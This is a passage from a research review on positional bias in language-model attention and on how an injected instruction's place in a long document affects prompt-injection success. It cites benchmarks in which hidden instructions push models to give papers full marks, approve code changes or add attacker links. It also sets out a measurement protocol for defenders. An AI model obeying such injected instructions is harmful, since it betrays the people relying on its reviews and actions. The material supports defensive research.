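| ½ | 2 | 0.080 | 0.126 | 0.207 | 0.588 |
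| ½ | 5 | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.242 | 0.265 |

Without residual connections, the peak is at token 3, one position before the end, as the formula predicts. With residual connections, a two-layer network favours the end. In a five-layer network, the mask's effect accumulates enough to raise the start as well, producing a shallow U whose right arm includes tokens 3 and 4.

Rotary encoding has a weaker effect. Wu and colleagues analysed the pairs of entries that turn most slowly, because earlier work suggested that trained models rely mainly on them. If the query and key start out pointing in nearly the same direction, the weight falls roughly as $e^{-c(i-j)^2\theta^2}$, where $\theta$ is the angle per token and $c$ a constant. At the typical angle they give, about 1/10,000 of a radian, the weight hardly falls over a few hundred tokens. The proof also requires the total turn to stay within half a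 circle, which at that angle limits it to about 31,000 tokens, so it does not establish a steady decline across a window of 128,000 tokens or more. In the small test networks, ALiBi's kind of decay reduced the preference for the start much more than rotary encoding did.

Layer normalisation, a step that rescales each token's vector, may also affect which positions a model favours, but the structural theory leaves it out. Herasimchyk and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that it makes attention favour recent tokens in a simplified model.

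### Attention sinks

The first token often receives a large attention weight. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, credit Xiao and colleagues (2023) with the term "attention sink" for such a token, which need not be a special marker. Xiao and colleagues studied models that attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, and found that these models must also keep the sink tokens to maintain their performance.

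*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that the first token's key and value vectors are unusually short. The keys still produce high attention scores because they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. Because the values are short, a large weight on the first token adds little to the output.

A sink is useful because a head has to place its attention weight somewhere, even where it has nothing to contribute. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the marker at the start of the text. That marker has the shortest value vector, so attending to it changes almost nothing.

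They argue that sinks protect a network from over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors too similar to tell apart. When they removed the start marker from Gemma's input, the effect of changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", spread much further through the other tokens' vectors. The need for protection should grow with network depth and text length, and their measurements are consistent with this. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8 rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 78% in the 405-billion-parameter one. They also trained networks of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, and those trained on only 128 tokens at a time formed almost no sinks.

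Networks can come to depend on the sink. When the start marker always came first in training, removing it afterwards made the sink disappear and raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56. Networks trained without such a marker still formed a sink on whatever token came first.

The sink is distinct from the advantage of early content, since the sink is one token and the advantage can extend over a whole passage. Larger Llama models also have more sinks, whereas the position gaps that Li and colleagues measured were smaller in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-1.7B. This comparison is only suggestive because it crosses model families. In an application, the sink usually falls on a start marker or the first word of the system instructions, far from an injected sentence at the top of a retrieved paper.

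### What training rewards

The explanations so far focus on the network's design. In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) focus on the training tasks instead. They argue that a model learns to favour both ends of a text because some of these tasks require information from anywhere in the text, while others require only the most recent part.

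They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In one task, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every item mattered equally. In the other task, it had to repeat the last few items, with the number drawn at random from one to seven. The final item was therefore always needed, while the seventh from the end was needed only one time in seven.

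Models trained to repeat the whole list did so almost perfectly, but they tended to begin with the first items. Models trained to repeat the last few items favoured the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks had a U-shaped accuracy curve. Llama remained nearly perfect after training on both, although it began its answers from either end of the list. Training on both tasks also produced a U-shaped curve when the models had to continue a sequence of symbols taken from the list, which is closer to ordinary language modelling, but Llama's curve was much shallower than GPT-2's.

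The preference for the end follows from the task. The preference for the start is more surprising, since no item was more important than another. Salvatore and colleagues suspected that it arose because the causal mask makes the model process text in one direction, and they trained two other kinds of model on the whole-list task. A recurrent network, which processes a list one item at a time and has no causal attention mask, also favoured the start, but T5, whose encoder can attend in both directions, did not. This supports their explanation, although T5 also differs from GPT-2 in other ways.

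They also disrupted the layers with strong sinks in the trained models. The GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped accuracy curve. Accuracy on the whole-list task fell most at the first item, while accuracy on the task with only recent items hardly fell. This links sinks to the use of early content more directly than attention weights can. However, the disruption affected entire attention layers, so it may have removed other functions too. Accuracy on the whole-list task also fell along the rest of the list, which suggests that sinks support retrieval in general, especially from the start.

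Further training can reduce a large model's weakness at certain positions. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) follows Hunyuan-A13B through additional training on long texts. In inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model at first gave the correct answer an especially low probability when the relevant passage lay between 30% and 80% of the way through. This weakness shrank considerably as training continued.

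### The position signal in hidden states

A model also carries information about position in its hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that this information affects retrieval, using a test in which Mistral-7B had to find one of 50 key-value pairs.

One experiment changed the causal mask in layers 2 to 8 so that the wanted pair could not attend to anything before it, as if it stood first in the list. Attention was measured in layers 15 to 20, where the mask was normal. Accuracy and attention to the pair rose at every position, and attention to a pair in the middle nearly matched attention to one at the start. The later layers must therefore have used something that the early layers passed on in the vectors.

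Changing the pair's position number in the rotary encoding had less effect. Giving it the last pair's number helped somewhat, but not enough to match the results at the ends. Giving it the first pair's number made results worse when the pair was actually near the end.

Yu and colleagues then looked for single entries in the vectors that rise or fall steadily along the text. Averaging over 2,000 random strings, they found such entries even in models without a positional encoding, which suggests that the mask is their main source. When they lowered entry 213 for one pair in Mistral, attention to that pair increased greatly.

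However, the mask experiment has another possible explanation. A pair that can't attend to earlier pairs also absorbs less of their content, so its vector is cleaner and the pair may be easier to find. The change to entry 213 does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that position itself matters.

### Where the explanations conflict

Most of these causes can operate together. Even the structural theory depends on training, which sets the attention weights and determines how much each layer adds to the existing vectors. The mixing shares that made the theory's predictions accurate came from trained models. A model's design limits which curves it can easily learn, and its training data influence which of those it learns.

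Researchers disagree about whether a U-shaped curve requires training data that favour both ends. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the curve appeared only when the correct item was first in some training examples and last in the rest. It did not appear when the correct items were spread evenly, or when they were always at the start, always in the middle or always at the end. Herasimchyk and colleagues, however, obtained a U-shaped curve for ALiBi models without using any words. The results may be compatible, because the first group measured accuracy in two-layer networks and the second measured influence in large trained models. Measuring both in the same network could settle the question.

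Researchers also disagree about the origin of sinks. Wu and colleagues attribute them to the causal mask, which lets every token attend to the first one. But the networks that Barbero and colleagues trained on short texts had a causal mask and formed almost no sinks. The mask may explain why a sink forms on the first token, but the need to limit mixing better explains why some networks form many more sinks than others.

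Position effects in nearly full context windows remain unexplained. Veseli and colleagues found that information at the start loses its advantage in such windows, while information at the end keeps it. The path-counting argument predicts a preference for the start and does not take the window's size into account. Earlier theoretical work by Barbero and others predicts that very long inputs erase information near the end, but that information held up best in Veseli and colleagues' measurements. The experiments behind the structural theory stopped at 2,048 tokens, and those on training demands used lists of 64 items, so neither reached the lengths at which the shift occurs.

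## How is the weight given to each position measured?

The studies described so far measured several quantities, including attention weights, influence on the next word and the share of correct answers, and these do not always agree. Attention weights take the least computation to obtain and are the weakest evidence of which parts of the text a model uses. Altering a passage and recording how the output changes takes more computation, but it directly tests the passage's influence.

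### Average attention weight

Any curve of attention against position depends on which layers, heads and tokens the researchers average over. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) took the attention weights from the step at which the model predicts the first token of its answer, and averaged them over all layers and heads, and over all tokens in each passage. When they gave 20 passages to a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model, the passages at the start and end received more weight than those in the middle. This U shape remained after they shuffled the passages, so it did not come from the passages' content.

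*AttnTrace* (2025) averages over every token of the answer as well. If a model writes a long review and follows an injected instruction only in the last sentence, the weights at the first token may not show this, and an average over hundreds of answer tokens would weaken the signal. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds up the weights of a passage's tokens instead of averaging them, which favours longer passages.

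Attention sinks can distort all of these figures. Suppose an input consists of ten passages of 100 tokens, the first token receives a weight of 0.6, and the other 999 tokens share the remaining 0.4 equally. The first passage then averages 0.0064 per token and every other passage 0.0004, a sixteenfold difference caused by one token. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the sink separately. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues, 2026) does so for the start and end markers when measuring attention in blocks of 128 tokens. A sink in the system instructions does not inflate any passage's average, but heads that put most of their weight on it count for less when passages are compared.

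Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether a model tends to use the passages it gives the most attention. They took 712 questions that Vicuna had answered wrongly when the right passage was in the middle, and for each one found the passage whose wording most resembled Vicuna's answer. In 74% of cases that passage was among the ten with the most attention, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is a clear correlation, but it does not show that the attention caused the wrong answers.

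### Attention rollout

An average over layers ignores the mixing of tokens that builds up from one layer to the next. Attention rollout tracks it by multiplying the layers' matrices:

$$P = R_T R_{T-1}\cdots R_1.$$

Here $R_t$ is the mixture of attention and residual connection from the previous section. Attention is averaged over the heads of layer $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is its share of the mixture. The last row of $P$ gives each input token's total weight at the final position, as in the four-token examples.

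The common version of rollout, which Herasimchyk and colleagues credit to Abnar and Zuidema (2020), sets $\lambda_t$ to ½ in every layer. Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted gradient-based influence much better with measured shares than with ½. They also checked the predictions without gradients, by setting one token's input vector to zero at a time, leaving all positions unchanged, and recording how much the score of the predicted word changed. On average over ten models, the rollout's error was 0.10 with measured shares, 0.63 with shares of ½ and 0.64 without residual connections. The two measures of influence differed by 0.06, so the error with measured shares is not much larger than the uncertainty about the target.

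These figures are averages of influence by position over 1,000 texts, so they do not establish that rollout can identify the passage that mattered in a particular text. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, tested this on 576 short prompts with four models of up to 4 billion parameters. They chose 12 tokens in each prompt, replaced them one at a time, using two random substitutes for each, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. They then compared the ranking of the 12 tokens by measured effect with the ranking by rollout. The average rank correlation was between −0.03 and 0.32, depending on the task, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

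Rollout mostly ranked tokens by how early they came, while the measured effects hardly depended on position in these prompts. Jin and colleagues attribute this ranking to rollout adding up all the routes a token has through the layers, since early tokens have many. Their own score uses only the best route, which is the shortest when each step's length is 1 divided by its weight. A step with a weight of 0.5 has a length of 2 and one with a weight of 0.01 has a length of 100, so a single low-weight step rules a route out. This score correlated at 0.48 to 0.63 with the effect of a single replacement, close to the agreement between two different replacements of the same token, which was 0.59 to 0.71.

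The two groups' results are compatible, since one concerns the average effects of position and the other the effect of content within a prompt. Jin and colleagues also used shares of ½, which Herasimchyk and colleagues found inaccurate, so rollout might have done better with measured shares. The prompts Jin and colleagues used had at most 307 tokens, too few to show how either score behaves in a long document.

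Rollout takes a lot of computing resources for long documents because it needs the complete attention matrices. For a 12,000-token paper and a 36-layer model, these matrices contain about 5.2 billion numbers, even after averaging over heads. Fast implementations of attention also do not output these matrices.

### Calibration with a dummy passage

Hsieh and colleagues proposed a way to separate the attention a passage receives for its content from the attention it receives for its position. They assume that the two simply add up:

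$$\text{Attn}(x,k) = \text{rel}(x) + \text{bias}(k) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\text{rel}(x)$ is the relevance of passage $x$, $\text{bias}(k)$ is the effect of position $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. To estimate the bias, they put the same uninformative passage at every position in turn and record its attention weight. Subtracting this baseline from a real passage's weight at the same position removes $\text{bias}(k)$. What remains is the real passage's relevance minus the dummy's, and since the dummy's relevance is the same everywhere, it does not affect the ranking.

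Suppose the passage at position 1 has a raw weight of 0.12 and the passage at position 10 has 0.06. By raw weight, the first passage looks twice as important. If the dummy passage received 0.11 at position 1 and 0.03 at position 10, subtracting those weights leaves 0.01 and 0.03, so the passage at position 10 now ranks higher.

The result can depend on the assumption that the two parts add. If the raw weight at position 1 were 0.15, subtracting the baseline would leave 0.04 and rank that passage first again. Dividing by the baseline would give 1.36 for position 1 and 2 for position 10, which keeps the tenth passage ahead. Hsieh and colleagues tested the additive form and the form that corresponds to division on Vicuna. If the additive form is right, the difference in attention between two passages should be about the same at every position. Differences at one position had a rank correlation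 of 0.76 with differences at another, compared with 0.75 in the test of the other form, so the data hardly favour either.

#### Gains from calibration

The researchers first used the corrected weights to find the passage that contained the answer when it was in the middle. With 20 passages, the right one was among the three with the highest raw weights in 21% of cases, slightly above the 15% expected from guessing. With the corrected weights, it was among the top three in 68% of cases. The model had evidently distinguished the relevant passage from the others, but the effect of position hid this in the raw weights.

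They then changed the attention weights while the model was answering, so that each passage's share followed its corrected weight. They did this only in the last 16 of 32 layers, because changes to earlier ones could make the output unstable. The tests used Vicuna and another 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu, on the Google questions from the 2023 study and on SynthWiki, a set of questions about invented people. With 20 passages, accuracy in per cent before and after calibration was as follows:

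| Model and questions | Answer 1st | Answer 10th | Answer 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Google questions | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 |
| Tulu, Google questions | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 |
| Vicuna, SynthWiki | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 |
| Tulu, SynthWiki | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 |

Accuracy for answers in the middle rose by 8 to 15 points. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the attention and the answers improved. But accuracy at the best and worst positions still differed by 15 to 21 points after calibration, so either the correction was incomplete or the position effect has other causes too. Vicuna also lost accuracy on the Google questions when the answer came first. The method requires an extra run of the model for each position. Hsieh and colleagues also warn that a preference for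 the start and end may be useful in some tasks.

#### Later versions

Tang and colleagues tried to avoid the extra runs by estimating the baseline from the input itself. They assumed that most passages are irrelevant, left out those with the most attention, and fitted a curve of attention against position to the rest. They then used the corrected weights to move the most relevant passages to the end of the input before the model answered. In inputs of about 28,000 tokens, the correction left one model's accuracy unchanged at 94.8%. For another model, which had a strong bias toward the end of the input, the correction raised accuracy from 47.2% to 55.8%, but sorting the passages by raw attention five times in a row raised it to 70.7%. These results need some caution because the researchers chose the settings on the same questions they used for the test, and they disclose that an automated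 research system designed and ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper.

Schuhmacher and colleagues adapted the idea to embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for search. They found that the vector represents the first part of a document better than later parts. Their correction gives every block of tokens the same total attention from the start marker, whose vector represents the document, and keeps the proportions of attention within each block. It takes two runs of the model, regardless of the number of positions. Unlike the dummy-passage method, it makes the blocks equal whatever they contain, so it corrects the bias but cannot measure how relevant a passage is.

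### Why a large weight does not prove influence

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, show what the attention weight leaves out even within a single layer. The missing factors are the length and direction of the token's value vector. They define the contribution of token $j$ to the output at position $i$ as

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cos(o_i, v_j),$$

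where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the value vector after the head's output projection, and $o_i$ the output. The contributions add up to 1, but single ones can be negative.

Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are the numbers −0.25 and 6. The output is 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 6 = −0.2 + 1.2 = 1. The first token has four times the attention weight of the second, but it contributes −0.2 to the output while the second contributes 1.2. Attention sinks resemble the first token. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the value vectors of sinks tend to point against those of other tokens, so a sink can partly cancel the other tokens' contributions to a head's output.

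They tested their measure on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and texts of up to 512 tokens. In each layer, they set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. Removing tokens with large contributions harmed predictions most, and raw attention weight was the worst of the four rankings they compared. They left the sinks out of this test because removing them harms a model disproportionately, although sinks carry hardly any meaning. A drop in performance after removing a token therefore does not always mean that the model was using the token's content.

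Contribution within a layer is still not influence on the answer, since later layers can ignore or cancel what an earlier one passed on.

### Layer-wise attribution

Attribution methods trace the model's final prediction back to parts of the input or of the network. Rahimi and colleagues applied one of them, layer conductance, to the effect of position in January 2026. The calculation starts from an input of zeros and moves in small steps to the real one. At each step it multiplies the change in a token's hidden state by the sensitivity of the next-word score to that state. For the state at position $s$ in layer $\ell$, which has entries $h_{\ell,s,d}$, the total is

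$$C_\ell(s) = \sum_d \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}\,\frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

where $f$ is the score of the next word and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the empty input to 1 at the real one.

To separate the effect of position from that of wording, they slid a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so that every word they counted appeared once in each of the ten positions. They used eight texts (two stories, three encyclopaedia articles and three scientific abstracts) and a copy of one story with its words in random order. They tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B.

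If position made no difference, the last two of the ten words would have a fifth of the total importance. In early layers they had 30 to 40%, and their share grew with depth until nearly all of it was on the final word. The share of the first two words peaked in early layers, at more than 25% in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, and then declined. The curves were nearly the same for all texts, including the scrambled one, with correlations above 0.99. A tall peak at the end would by itself produce high correlations, so this figure is weaker evidence of agreement at the start and in the middle. The dip in the middle was clearer with windows of 50 words.

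The weight on the final word grows partly because the model predicts the next word from the last position's vector alone. After the last layer, every other position must therefore have an importance of zero. By then, attention has copied information from earlier words into the last position's vector. Importance in the late layers therefore shows where information has collected, while importance in the early layers is a better guide to which words the model uses. The longest windows had 50 words, so the results may not hold for a full context window.

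Gradient-based scores are also less reliable for single tokens than for averages. In Jin and colleagues' artificial tasks, the correlation between a simple gradient score and the effect of replacing a token was only 0.18 to 0.33.

### Removing or altering a passage

The direct test of a passage's influence is to run the model with and without it and compare the outputs. This test needs no access to attention weights, so it also works for commercial models. But deleting a passage shortens the input and shifts everything after it, which can change the output even if the passage's content had no effect. Replacing the passage with a neutral one that has the same number of tokens keeps the input length and all other positions unchanged.

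The choice of substitute adds noise to the measurement. Jin and colleagues found that two random substitutes for the same token often gave different rankings, so they averaged the two. A defender should likewise use several neutral passages as substitutes.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines a related kind of experiment, in which researchers switch off one attention head and attribute any loss of performance to that head. It recommends checking that the intervention does what the researchers intended, comparing the results with matched controls, and using a measure that can rise or fall. The last point also applies to injected instructions. If a model follows a test instruction 100% of the time at every position, the success rate can't show a position effect, but the probability the model assigns to the instructed answer may still vary with position.

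### A measurement protocol for defenders

A defender can use the same design to test how an acting model responds to a harmless test instruction or how well a detector flags it. The wording of the passage containing the instruction stays the same throughout the test. Each input has a baseline control, with a neutral passage of equal length in the same place.

Position and length need separate treatment. If $a$ tokens come before the passage, $b$ come after it and the passage has $p$, the total length is

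$$L = a + p + b.$$

It is impossible to change one of $a$, $b$ and $L$ and keep the other two fixed, so a single comparison can't show which of them matters. Several comparisons together can narrow it down. For a passage of 100 tokens, they could look like this:

| Input | Tokens before | Tokens after | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 6,900 | 8,000 |
| Passage moved | 6,900 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
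| Text added after it | 1,000 | 30,900 | 32,000 |
| Text added before it | 25,000 | 6,900 | 32,000 |

If adding text after the passage lowers the success rate and adding the same amount before it does not, distance from the end is a more likely cause than length alone. A full test would include more positions, including the very start and end, and would report each length both in tokens and as a fraction of the context window. If the detector processes text in segments, the test would also record the passage's distance from the nearest segment boundary.

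The order of the surrounding text should rotate. With ten filler pages, moving the first page to the end nine times gives ten orders, counting the original. Each page occupies each place once, so an unusually distracting page doesn't favour any one position. Schuhmacher and colleagues used every possible order of the articles in each document, which for six articles means 720 orders.

Repetition only helps if it includes new texts. Schuhmacher and colleagues made their 10,080 six-article documents from just 14 sets of articles, so they calculated their errors by set rather than treating the documents as independent. Similarly, a defender who tests five positions, three lengths and ten rotations with 40 sets of filler pages has 6,000 runs but only 40 independent sets. To obtain a 95% interval for the difference between two positions, the defender can draw 40 sets at random with replacement,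 compute the difference, repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Jin and colleagues calculated their intervals this way by resampling prompts.

*Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes a benchmark that separates the effect of position from the effect of length in an existing collection of documents. It sorts search questions into four groups by the length of the document containing the answer, up to 2,048 tokens, and compares positions only within a group. Position bias was widespread among the ten embedding models tested and grew with document length.

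A position may score lowest in a first round by chance, so a defender should test it again on new filler texts before changing a defence. Jin and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their code, sample sizes and decision rule before they measured any effects in the final test.

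## Does an injected instruction's place change how a model responds?

An injected instruction's position can change how often a model follows it, but the most effective position differs between models. Two groups tested this directly in 2026 by hiding an instruction at the beginning, middle or end of long documents. One found that the instruction was least effective at the beginning. The other found that the instruction had only a small effect on the newest models, and that this effect was largest at the beginning.

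### Four document tasks and one small model

LongPIBench, which Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, has four tasks. The acting model reviews a scientific paper and rates it from 1 to 9, decides whether a résumé fits a job description, summarises an email thread and drafts a reply, or comments on a code change and decides whether to approve it. The injected instruction succeeds if the model rates the paper 8 or 9, judges the candidate qualified, includes the attacker's link in the summary, or approves the change.

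For each task, the researchers had GPT-5 write 100 synthetic documents. Their default acting model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and their default injection claims to come from someone in authority, such as a conference organiser. The success rates were as follows:

| Task | No injection | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.03 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Résumé screening | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
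| Email summary | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Code review | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Only code review shows a large effect. Success rose by 32 points between the front and the middle, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The nine-point rise for email could be chance, since each rate has a margin of up to about ten points. The eight-point rise for paper review is probably real, although the two 95% intervals nearly overlap. The résumé results can't show a position effect because the instruction always succeeded. On real résumés the same style of injection succeeded in 42% of cases, which would have left room for a difference between positions.

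In all four tasks, the instruction worked about as well in the middle as at the end. A 12,000-token paper fills about 9% of this model's 128K window. But when inputs filled a similar share of the window, Veseli and colleagues generally found that models used ordinary facts in the middle less well than those at either end. A model's accuracy on facts at some position therefore does not reliably predict whether it will obey an instruction there.

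The test also changed the instruction's surroundings along with its position. In the papers, the three positions were the introduction, the methodology and the conclusion. In the résumés, they were the education section, the work experience and a footnote, and in the emails, the middle position was inside an attachment. A model may treat a sentence in a footnote differently from one in a list of jobs. Rotating the surrounding text, as in the protocol above, would separate the effect of position from that of the surroundings.

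Liu and colleagues suggest that the trusted instructions, which come before the document, are less likely to override an injected instruction that comes late. This would explain the weak results at the front, but not why injections in the middle do as well as those at the end. The exact rates should also be treated with caution. In their comparison of defences, the same style of injection against the same model, with no defence, has a success rate of 0.97 for email, compared with 0.70 here. That difference is larger than any effect of position in the email task.

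### Grading with newer models

In *This is an Excellent Paper*, a report from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested models as graders on 72 student papers and 72 much longer research papers. A model gave each paper 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria, for a maximum of 10. The frontier models were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and the researchers ran GPT-5.2 both with no reasoning before its answer and with a little. They also included GPT-4o mini as an example of an older, less capable model.

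Every model graded each paper without an injection and in six contaminated versions, one for each combination of three positions and two injection lengths. The short injection was one sentence, and the long one was a paragraph that claimed authority over all other instructions. Both asked for full marks. Ten repetitions gave 1,440 gradings per model and condition, and about 40,000 in total for the four frontier configurations, but these all come from only 144 papers.

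Across the frontier models, injections raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of ten. The effect was largest at the beginning, smaller in the middle and smallest at the end. The individual models differed much more:

- Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to the long injection at the beginning or middle of the research papers, where its scores rose by more than 10 percentage points. Injections at the end had little or no effect.
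- GPT-4o mini's scores rose by nearly 20 points on average, and most when the long injection was at the end.
- Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 hardly responded at any position.

The pooled order of the three positions may therefore reflect Gemini's behaviour more than a tendency that the models share.

The two studies also measured different things. Wanjura and colleagues measured the average change in score, while LongPIBench measures how often the output reaches the attacker's goal. Suppose a model normally gives a paper 5 out of 10 and the attacker's goal is at least 8. The average rises by one point whether one grading in five jumps to 10 or every grading rises to 6, but 20% of gradings reach the goal in the first case and none do in the second. A small average change can therefore include occasional complete successes, which matter most to a conference with a fixed acceptance threshold.

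### Other results from 2026

In most further tests, injections worked best at the end. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 conference papers, and varied the position of a hidden instruction for one model, Gemini-3-Flash. In this test, they counted how many of the about 79 papers that the model had rated below 8 without an injection got a higher rating with one.

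Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, tested agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps by calling tools and reading the results. They put an identical instruction at the start, middle or end of a file, message or other source. They counted only the runs in which the agent had read the instruction, so a low rate can't mean that the agent never reached it. The results of both studies, in per cent, are as follows:

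| Task and model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review, Gemini-3-Flash | 73.4 | 58.2 | 91.1 |
| Tool use, GPT-4o | 39.5 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| Coding, GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| Office workflows, GPT-5.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.7 |

Gemini-3-Flash shows a U-shaped curve like those for ordinary facts, with the end well above the start. An instruction a quarter of the way through also raised 58.2% of the ratings. The advantage of the end over the start is clear, but with so few papers, the advantage of the start over the middle is barely larger than its margin of error. Because the researchers had selected papers with low ratings, some ratings might have risen on a second run anyway, but this would affect all positions equally.

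In the agent tests, only GPT-4o, the older model, was clearly more likely to follow an instruction placed at the end. For GPT-5.4, position made a difference of at most a few points. The kind of source mattered more. On average, GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction 2.6 times as often in a project's documentation as in its code or data files, possibly because people often put genuine instructions in documentation. This supports the concern that LongPIBench's position effects come partly from differences between the sections of its documents.

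#### Time and position in agents

For an agent, "early" can mean early in a text or early in the task. *ToolHazard* (2026), a benchmark of 87 agent tasks with about 16 steps each, varied both. Injections succeeded more often when the agent met them at an early step and when they were in a later field of a tool's response. These findings are compatible because the latest tool result is usually at the end of the agent's input when it chooses its next step, whether the task has just begun or is nearly finished. An injection met at an early step also leaves the agent more steps in which to act on it.

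But the early and late injections in *ToolHazard* also came through different tools, and Guo and colleagues found no such effect of timing in a better-controlled test. They had an agent read its sources in all 24 possible orders, over 1,440 runs, and how early the agent read the injected instruction hardly affected whether the injection succeeded. The test used the office workflows, where few injections succeeded, so it could have missed a modest difference.

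### Testing the explanations

The disagreement between LongPIBench and the Wharton study could come from differences in the model, the task, the style of the injection, the length of the text or the position of the trusted instruction. The evidence is strongest for the model and the injection style, because changing either one alone can reverse the effect of position.

Wanjura and colleagues' results show that the effect of position depends on the model. When Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o mini graded the same papers with the same injections, Gemini 3 Pro was least vulnerable to injections at the end, while GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable there. LongPIBench's position results come from a single small model, so the choice of model alone could explain why they differ from the Wharton averages. Model family is also a poor predictor of the effect. Gemini-3-Flash responded most to an instruction at the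 end of a paper, where Gemini 3 Pro hardly responded at all, although those two tests also used different wordings and rating scales.

Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) found in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* that the effect of position depended on the injection's style. When their coding agent had read a plain instruction, it complied in 8% of cases if the instruction was at the beginning of a file and 2% if it was at the end. With another style of injection, compliance rose from 6% at the beginning to 20% at the end. The agent opened the file about equally often in every condition, so the reversal came from how it responded to the text.

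Style also changes the overall success rate by more than position does. In Li and colleagues' tests on Gemini-3-Flash, the share of ratings that the injection raised ranged from 37% to 100% when only the wording changed, and from 58% to 91% when only the position changed. In LongPIBench's résumé task, GPT-4.1 followed a plain instruction in 18% of cases and one that claimed authority in 98%. A test can miss a position effect if the injection is so weak that it fails at every position or so strong that it always succeeds.

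The task and its material also matter, but it's less clear how they change the effect of position. In LongPIBench, the same model showed a large position effect for code and at most a small one for papers. Responses also varied with the documents in the peer-review benchmark by Li and colleagues, even with the instruction always at the beginning. GPT-4o-mini raised its rating of 92% of the low-rated papers from one year of a conference and 26% of those from another, on the same rating scale. But LongPIBench and the Wharton study both had models assess papers, so a difference between tasks can't fully explain why their results disagree.

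#### Text length

Gemini 3 Pro's weakness appeared mainly in the longer papers, which suggests that length plays a part. But the longer papers were professional research papers and the shorter ones were student essays, so the two groups differ in more than length.

Liu and colleagues tested length more directly by giving the model only a paper's abstract, the abstract with two further sections, or the whole paper. Without a defence, Llama-3.1-8B followed the injected instruction in 92, 93 and 98% of cases, so the added text made little difference. MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained to resist injections, followed it in 0, 2 and 78% of cases. The whole-paper figures may not be comparable with the others, because they equal the averages over all four of the benchmark's tasks. MetaSecAlign's figure for papers alone is 100%, which would make its increase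 even steeper.

Added text thus seems to weaken a model's resistance more than it changes the behaviour of a model that has none. This could also explain Gemini 3 Pro's results, since it resisted most injections but had trouble in the longer papers. In their coding tests, however, Guo and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant trend towards fewer successes in longer files.

#### The place of the trusted instruction

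The distance between an injected instruction and the trusted one depends on where each is placed. For GPT models, Liu and colleagues put the trusted instruction in the system prompt and the document in the user's message, so the beginning of the document was closest to the trusted instruction and the end was closest to the model's answer. If an application puts the trusted instruction after the document, the end of the document is closest to that instruction.

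One of LongPIBench's defences repeats the task after the document, which puts a trusted instruction between the injected one and the answer. With Llama, this lowered the injection's success rate by at most four points on any of the four tasks. The order of the two instructions apparently mattered little for this model and this strong injection.

An injection's success can also depend on which part of the input contains it. In tests with technical compliance documents, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found that injections succeeded 57.0% of the time when placed inside the source document and 73.2% of the time when appended to the prompt. The appended text came later and was also outside the document, where a model might take it for the operator's own words, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

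### Stronger injections

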